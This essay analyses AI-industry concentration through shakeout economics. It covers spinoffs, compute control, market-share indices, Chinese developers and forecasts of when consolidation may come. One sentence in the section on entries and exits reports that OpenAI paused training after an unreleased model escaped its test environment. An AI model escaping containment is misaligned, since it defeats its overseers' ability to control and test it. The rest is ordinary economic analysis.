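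*Latent Submarket Dynamics and Industry Evolution* (Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper, 2014) traces the laser industry's shakeout to a change in solid-state lasers, which are made from crystals. Around 1988, engineers found a practical way to power them with small semiconductor lasers. This made solid-state lasers cheaper to use and made it feasible to convert their light to other wavelengths, so they could compete for customers who had needed other types. Their share of lasers other than semiconductor lasers rose from 2% in 1994 to 40% in 2007. The larger market made research more profitable for large firms, and the shakeout began after 1996.

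The survival records support this explanation. Before 1988, early entrants survived no longer than later ones. After 1988 they survived longer, which is hard to explain if they had simply been better firms all along. The new technology also made firms less likely to leave a submarket, mainly if they made many types of laser, as one would expect if such firms could use the same research in several products.

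General AI models already combine many submarkets. Korinek and Vipra point out that a single model can edit text, plan a holiday, check computer code and give health advice. Its developer can spread the cost of training over all these uses. This makes AI more like televisions and penicillin, industries whose shakeouts began early and which, according to Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper, had no truly separate submarkets.

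Customers with special needs do not by themselves create a separate submarket. A hospital can adapt a general AI model with its own patient data, so the model's developer still benefits from its size. Specialist developers have better prospects where they need different research, as they may for robotics, biology or small AI models that run on a phone. Submarkets can also merge or split. After the Second World War, one type of camera served both serious hobbyists and casual photographers. Later, two new types divided these customers again, and new firms entered the industry. A split between expensive AI models for research and cheap ones for everyday work could also draw in new firms if the two came to need different technology.

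### Founders from rival developers

Latecomers, including many of the leading car makers, have also succeeded through their founders' experience. Klepper classified 145 of the 725 firms that entered the American car industry as spinoffs, founded by people who had worked for or founded another car maker. Spinoffs made up 48% of entrants in the Detroit area and 15% elsewhere. His explanation is that employees of successful firms learn more, so these firms produce more and better spinoffs.

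The parent firm mattered more once entry became difficult. Of the spinoffs that entered between 1905 and 1909, 37% came from parents that lasted at least ten years, compared with 62% of later spinoffs. This fits Klepper's model, in which falling prices raise the ability a newcomer needs. In *Silicon Valley Chip off the Old Detroit Bloc*, Klepper (2007) saw a close resemblance between Detroit and Silicon Valley. In *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, Klepper (2009) used spinoffs to explain how the car and integrated circuit industries each clustered in one place. Two former leaders of Fairchild Semiconductor founded Intel in 1968, and it later outgrew Fairchild.

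Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk co-founded OpenAI before starting xAI. Anthropic briefly led a widely used ranking of AI models in March 2024, and in November 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked its Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra above all other models. Anthropic has therefore caught up with the company its founders left, at least in performance. Klepper's 2002 version of the model, unlike the 1996 version, allows a later entrant to catch up.

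Besides experience, a spinoff needs a great deal of money before it can recruit, because, as Korinek and Vipra note, AI researchers generally prefer employers with enough computing power for frontier work. Anthropic's investors include Alphabet and Amazon, which also sell computing power and develop their own AI models.

### Control of computing power and data

This dependence is central to a different explanation of why AI might become concentrated. Azoulay and colleagues build on the idea of complementary assets, the infrastructure and skills a firm needs to turn an invention into a successful product. They expect neither patents nor secrecy to keep capable newcomers out for long. Instead, they argue, established companies will control six assets that newcomers need:

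- computing infrastructure
- the ability to serve AI models to users
- safety and governance procedures
- the development of benchmarks
- large amounts of non-public training data
- data from users, which helps improve a model and so attracts more users

Google's search engine and Amazon's online shop show that this can happen even when competitors understand the technology well. In AI, Azoulay and colleagues expect newcomers to end up building applications on other companies' foundation models, much as app developers depend on the owners of smartphone platforms. Latecomers may already find it harder to get data. In one survey cited by Korinek and Vipra, 79% of American news sites blocked the software OpenAI uses to collect text.

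Klepper's model and the complementary assets argument both predict concentration, but they favour different companies. Cost spreading in Klepper's model favours the developers with the most sales, even if they rent their computers. The complementary assets argument favours large technology companies that control those assets, even if they entered late and still have few AI customers. The success of OpenAI and Anthropic shows that a developer doesn't have to start out with these assets. But both have taken large investments from companies that own them, so it is too early to conclude that their success refutes the complementary assets argument.

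The two explanations also differ on what could keep the market open. If control of these assets is the problem, governments could break up that control or require the owners to share the assets. Neither policy would remove the advantage of spreading training costs over more customers. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that such policies would overcome political opposition, and they see more hope in a "rogue" technology giant that releases its AI models openly to weaken its rivals. Their example was Meta, though they were unsure how long its commitment would last. A company can easily reverse such a strategy. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026).

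## What entry, exit and market shares in AI show so far

A shakeout can begin only after the number of producers has grown, and in AI that growth was fast. When Korinek and Vipra first described the market in September 2023, OpenAI had most of the sales and its GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4.

That count uses a fixed standard, which gets easier to meet as training methods improve. The number of developers that meet it can therefore rise every year even while fewer stay close to the best models. AI also has no equivalent of the *Thomas Register*, so the evidence on entry and exit comes mainly from reports about individual companies.

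### Entries and exits since 2023

The table lists prominent cases and is not a census.

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Elon Musk founds xAI | Entry |
| 2023 | Mistral starts up in France | Entry |
| 2024 | Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai license their technology to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which hire many of their staff | License-and-hire deals |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek, from China, undercuts American prices with its V2 model | Entry |
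| By 2025 | SSI, Reflection AI and Magic have raised venture capital | Entry |
| By July 2026 | Meta and xAI, now part of SpaceX, start renting out computing power | Possible retreat |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses frontier training | Pause |
| By September 2026 | Aleph Alpha, from Germany, has moved from frontier models to software that fits AI into companies' systems | Retreat |
| September 2026 | Cohere, from Canada, and Aleph Alpha sign a merger agreement | Merger |
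| Late 2026 | Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, raises $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop | Possible entry |

These cases include six clear entrants and four developers that gave up frontier work or lost much of their research staff. None of the four closed outright. On this evidence, exits have not overtaken entries, but the list probably misses many small failures. The blogger tmychow writes in *The Intelligence Consolidation* of "the rise and fall of dozens of frontier AI labs" within three years.

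Two of the events are less clearly exits than they seem. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI stopped frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. By November, however, OpenAI had a new model near the top of the rankings. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, calls Meta and xAI "former AI labs" because they now rent out computing power. Anthropic, for example, rents all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center for about $1.25 billion a month. Matsuoka takes such deals as a sign that both companies need less capacity than they had planned for. But a company can rent out spare chips and still train models, and SpaceX has kept the larger Colossus 2.

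The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha, a reported $20 billion deal, is the clearest case of consolidation (Deutscher 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter 2026) describes it as an attempt to rival OpenAI and Anthropic that still needs regulators' approval. Cohere's recurring revenue reached $240 million a year in 2026, while Aleph Alpha earned less than €1 million in 2023, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). By the end of April 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at $30 billion a year, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. A research project that cost both companies the same would therefore take up a share of Cohere's revenue about 125 times as large as its share of Anthropic's.

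The merged company plans to avoid direct competition by selling to businesses and governments that want to run AI on their own computers and under local rules. The Schwarz Group, owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, is investing €500 million and will supply computing power. If these customers only want the same technology run in a different place, they do not form a submarket that would protect Cohere from larger developers' research.

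Investors are still funding challengers. Mistral raised €3 billion a week before the merger agreement. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a news digest, relays a Financial Times report that Discovery Loop has hired 43 people and wants to speed up science with AI, though it may not train its own foundation models. Entry has not dwindled as it did in the car industry after 1910, but very few founders can raise $1.2 billion in a first funding round.

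### Why measures of concentration disagree

Market shares show whether the newcomers have won customers. The usual summary measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

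Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, and Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for AI and got very different results.

| Source | Period | HHI | Equal-sized firms | Basis for the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du | Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 | Estimates without sales volumes |
| Du | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 | Estimates without sales volumes |
| Akimitsu | July 2026 | At least 1,149 | At most 8.7 | Use on the platform OpenRouter |
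| Akimitsu | 2025 | About 490 | About 20 | Epoch AI's data on developers, apparently counts of models released |

The lowest score gives every model the same weight, so a developer that releases five models with hardly any users counts for more than one that releases a single model used by millions. Epoch AI's sample also includes 164 "frontier" models for 2025 alone, so it covers many more developers than the few with the best performance. The index is still useful as a rough count of active developers. It stayed near 500 from 2022 to 2026, without the rise that a severe shakeout would probably cause.

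OpenRouter passes requests from its customers to many companies' models. No developer had more than 19% of its traffic on 20 July 2026. Akimitsu squared only the shares of developers that OpenRouter listed by name, so 1,149 is a lower bound for the platform. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy straight from a developer. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) did not use OpenRouter's data because its choice of models and user base are limited, and because the figures lean towards models that are hard to buy elsewhere.

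Even on OpenRouter, the index depends on whether it is calculated from traffic or revenue. According to Matsuoka, Anthropic had about 11% of the platform's traffic in late May 2026 but about 42% of its revenue. Output from Anthropic's most expensive models cost $25 to $30 per million tokens, compared with less than 20 cents for one of DeepSeek's models. Anthropic's revenue share alone adds 42² = 1,764 points to the index, more than Akimitsu's total for all developers' traffic. If any other developer had more than 6% of the revenue, the index would exceed 1,800. Revenue is the better guide to cost spreading because a developer must recover its training costs from revenue.

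Du's estimates come closest to describing the whole market but are the hardest to check. Du collected OpenRouter prices for 318 models, 62 historical prices and Epoch AI's records, none of which show how much each developer sold. The trend is more believable than the exact scores, because it matches Korinek and Vipra's account of a market that OpenAI once dominated.

OpenAI's decline accounts for the entire fall in Du's index. Its share dropped from 65% to 34%, which cut its contribution from 4,225 points to 1,156. The combined contribution of all other developers rose from 333 points to 930. The four largest developers still had 81% of the market at the end, down from about 95%. OpenAI lost its dominance mainly to a few large rivals, including DeepSeek, whose share rose from zero to 13% in 18 months.

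Du calls the market of early 2026 "moderately concentrated", following the 2010 US merger guidelines, which apply that term to scores between 1,500 and 2,500. Akimitsu notes that the 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold for high concentration from 2,500 to 1,800. By that standard, a score of 2,086 indicates a highly concentrated market, as does every other score Du reports.

### Falling concentration before a shakeout

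Du describes the falling share of the four largest developers as consistent with Klepper's 1996 model, in which newcomers take market share during the early years. But that share would also fall in an industry that never had a shakeout, because almost any successful entry reduces concentration when one firm starts with 65% of the market. Some industries also go a long time without a shakeout. The number of American laser producers rose for 35 years, and the number of producers had not peaked by 1991 for seven of Agarwal's 33 products.

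Open-weight models may already have passed a turning point. Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads made between 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share then collapsed as thousands of hobbyists and small groups adapted image generators and other models. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, led by DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

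This rise does not show that a shakeout has started, since it spans less than a year and downloads bring in no revenue by themselves. Many of the small producers also adapt other developers' models instead of training their own. Three groups that mostly repackage models to run more efficiently had over 22% of recent downloads. A count of producers that includes such groups can keep growing while the number of companies that train large models shrinks.

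### Counting Chinese developers

Agarwal's historical counts covered only American manufacturers. A count of AI developers on the same basis would leave out Chinese organisations, which released 79 of the 164 models that Epoch AI recorded for 2025. American organisations released 68. Without the Chinese models, the total drops to 85 and the American share rises from 41% to 80%.

The effect on market shares is even larger. Chinese models had less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and, by Matsuoka's estimate, about 60% in mid-2026. Akimitsu puts the figure for July 2026 at 66%. Excluding Chinese models at 60% of traffic would multiply each remaining developer's share by 2.5 and its contribution to the HHI by 6.25. Anthropic's share would rise from 11% to about 28%, and its contribution from 121 points to about 760.

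Akimitsu also calculated the index by country and found that it rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models from part of the year. The complete data for 2025 imply an index of about 4,100, which still shows that China and the United States have widened their lead over other countries.

The right count of developers depends on the customer. A company whose security rules exclude Chinese models has far fewer suppliers than one that can switch freely between American and Chinese models. It could face a shakeout among American developers even while the number of developers worldwide was growing.

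### Changes at the top

Klepper observed that the market shares of an industry's largest firms eventually change more slowly and its leadership becomes stable. AI has not reached that point. According to Axios, OpenAI appeared to lead until autumn 2025, then Google, and by spring 2026 Anthropic, which had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses. In late April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 quickly joined the top models on key tests.

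The lead changed hands again in autumn 2026. On October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index, as the firm reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), although only selected users had access to it. Three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third.

Rankings of models make companies' positions look less stable than they are. tmychow found that a model stayed among the five most used on OpenRouter for just over six weeks on average, with a median of three weeks. But a developer can lose a place in the ranking to its own newer model and keep the customer. The companies with the best models have changed much less. Korinek and Vipra's top four in November 2024 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and three of these four held the top three places two years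 later. All three were working on AI before 2023. As in cars and tires, early entrants have done best so far, even though they keep overtaking one another.

Business leaders told Axios that their IT teams avoid long commitments to one model so that they can switch. A large developer spreads its research costs over its sales, and it can lose those sales if customers switch easily.

### Forecasts of an oligopoly

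In an essay written when GPT-4.5 was new, tmychow makes the future of the industry depend on how long scaling laws keep holding. There are four cases:

- **Progress stops.** Open-weight models catch up, and most of the profit goes to whoever owns the most popular product.
- **Scaling weakens.** Progress depends on separate research ideas, and several developers survive in their own niches.
- **Scaling continues until AI can match people at most work.** Training becomes so expensive that only a few developers survive.
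- **AI goes far beyond human ability.** Even developers with no special advantage capture enormous value, though property rights may no longer work as they do now.

The first and third cases fit Klepper's model, in which size helps only while research keeps paying off.

tmychow bets on continued scaling and estimates that a training run in 2028 will cost about $19 billion and need a data center costing $152–304 billion. Even the lower figure would have taken all of Microsoft's cash plus a year of its free cash flow. Chip manufacturing shows what such costs can do. In the early 2000s, 26 companies could make the 130-nanometre chips of the day, but by 2020 only three could make 7-nanometre chips. A developer does not have to own its data centers, however. Anthropic rents Colossus 1 for about $15 billion a year, half of its annual rate of sales in April 2026. Rising costs therefore put most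 pressure on developers with too little revenue to pay such a rent.

Matsuoka's forecast for 2026–2030 is mainly about who owns the computers. It gives probabilities for five scenarios:

| Scenario | Probability | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating landlord oligopoly | 25% | Owners of older, paid-off chips set prices, and AI developers rent from them |
| Commoditization crash | 25% | Demand disappoints, and owners of expensive new chips lose money |
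| Jevons absorption | 20% | Cheaper AI creates enough demand to fill all the new data centers |
| System-layer re-differentiation | 18% | Profits move from AI models to the systems built around them |
| Geopolitical bifurcation | 12% | Export controls split the world market |

In the "landlord" scenario, cheap old hardware protects its owners from newcomers. Matsuoka measures the cost of moving data through a chip's memory, a process that limits how fast the chip can generate text. In 2026, a newcomer with new chips pays about $0.174 per petabyte, while the owner of paid-off chips pays $0.054. As newer chips age, the advantage rotates among companies that bought the previous generation.

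Matsuoka expects a major developer to merge or need rescue financing only in the crash scenario. The 25% is the probability of that crash, not the probability that a few AI developers will dominate. The probabilities are personal judgements, and the one for a crash rose from 15% to 30% and then fell to 25% over several revisions.

Matsuoka estimates that the cost of a frontier training run would rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18–38 billion in 2030, while matching the previous generation of models would cost about $5 million. If both estimates hold, the number of frontier developers could fall, as in a shakeout, while many new companies enter with models one generation behind.

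### When a shakeout might come

Jovanovic and Tse found that shakeouts come sooner where prices fall faster, which gives a rough way to estimate the timing. They explain this by the replacement of equipment, not by Klepper's cost spreading. When a new industry starts, firms buy a first wave of equipment. As the price of the product falls, old equipment eventually earns less than it costs to maintain, and some firms leave instead of replacing it. For example, the planes of American airlines that went out of business were 17 years old on average, compared with about 10 for the survivors.

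Their model gives the number of years until the first replacement, T, from this equation:

(r + c)·(r + g)/c = g·e^(−rT) + r·e^(gT)

Here g is the rate at which the product's price falls, r is the interest rate and c is the yearly cost of maintaining equipment that costs $1 to buy. Jovanovic and Tse set r at 0.07 and estimated c at 0.039 from eight products. The resulting curve explained about half the variation in when those products' shakeouts began.

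The equation can be applied to AI using Du's price data. Across all models, prices fell by about 41% a year (g = 0.525), which implies a shakeout after 5.6 years. Prices of the most expensive models fell by only about 18% a year (g = 0.193), which implies 11.5 years, but they moved too irregularly for this rate to mean much. If the count starts in June 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, the shakeout would start in early 2026 or at the end of 2031. The earlier date has passed without a clear fall in the number of developers.

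Counting from 2020 may be wrong, because few companies entered at first. Jovanovic and Tse also counted from the start of the entry wave to the middle of the shakeout. This brought the sample to 16 products, two of which had not yet had a shakeout, and raised the estimate of c to 0.078. With an entry wave that began in 2023, the middle of an AI shakeout would fall between mid-2027 and 2032.

Neither range is very reliable. For products in the original sample, the first version of the equation predicts that the shakeout would begin after 11 years for fluorescent lamps and 37 years for zippers, but it actually began after 2 and 63 years. The choice of price affects the result just as much. Matsuoka cites an estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, much faster than the price of penicillin, which fell fastest in the sample. At that rate, the equation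 puts the start of the shakeout in 2022, before most of today's developers had entered.
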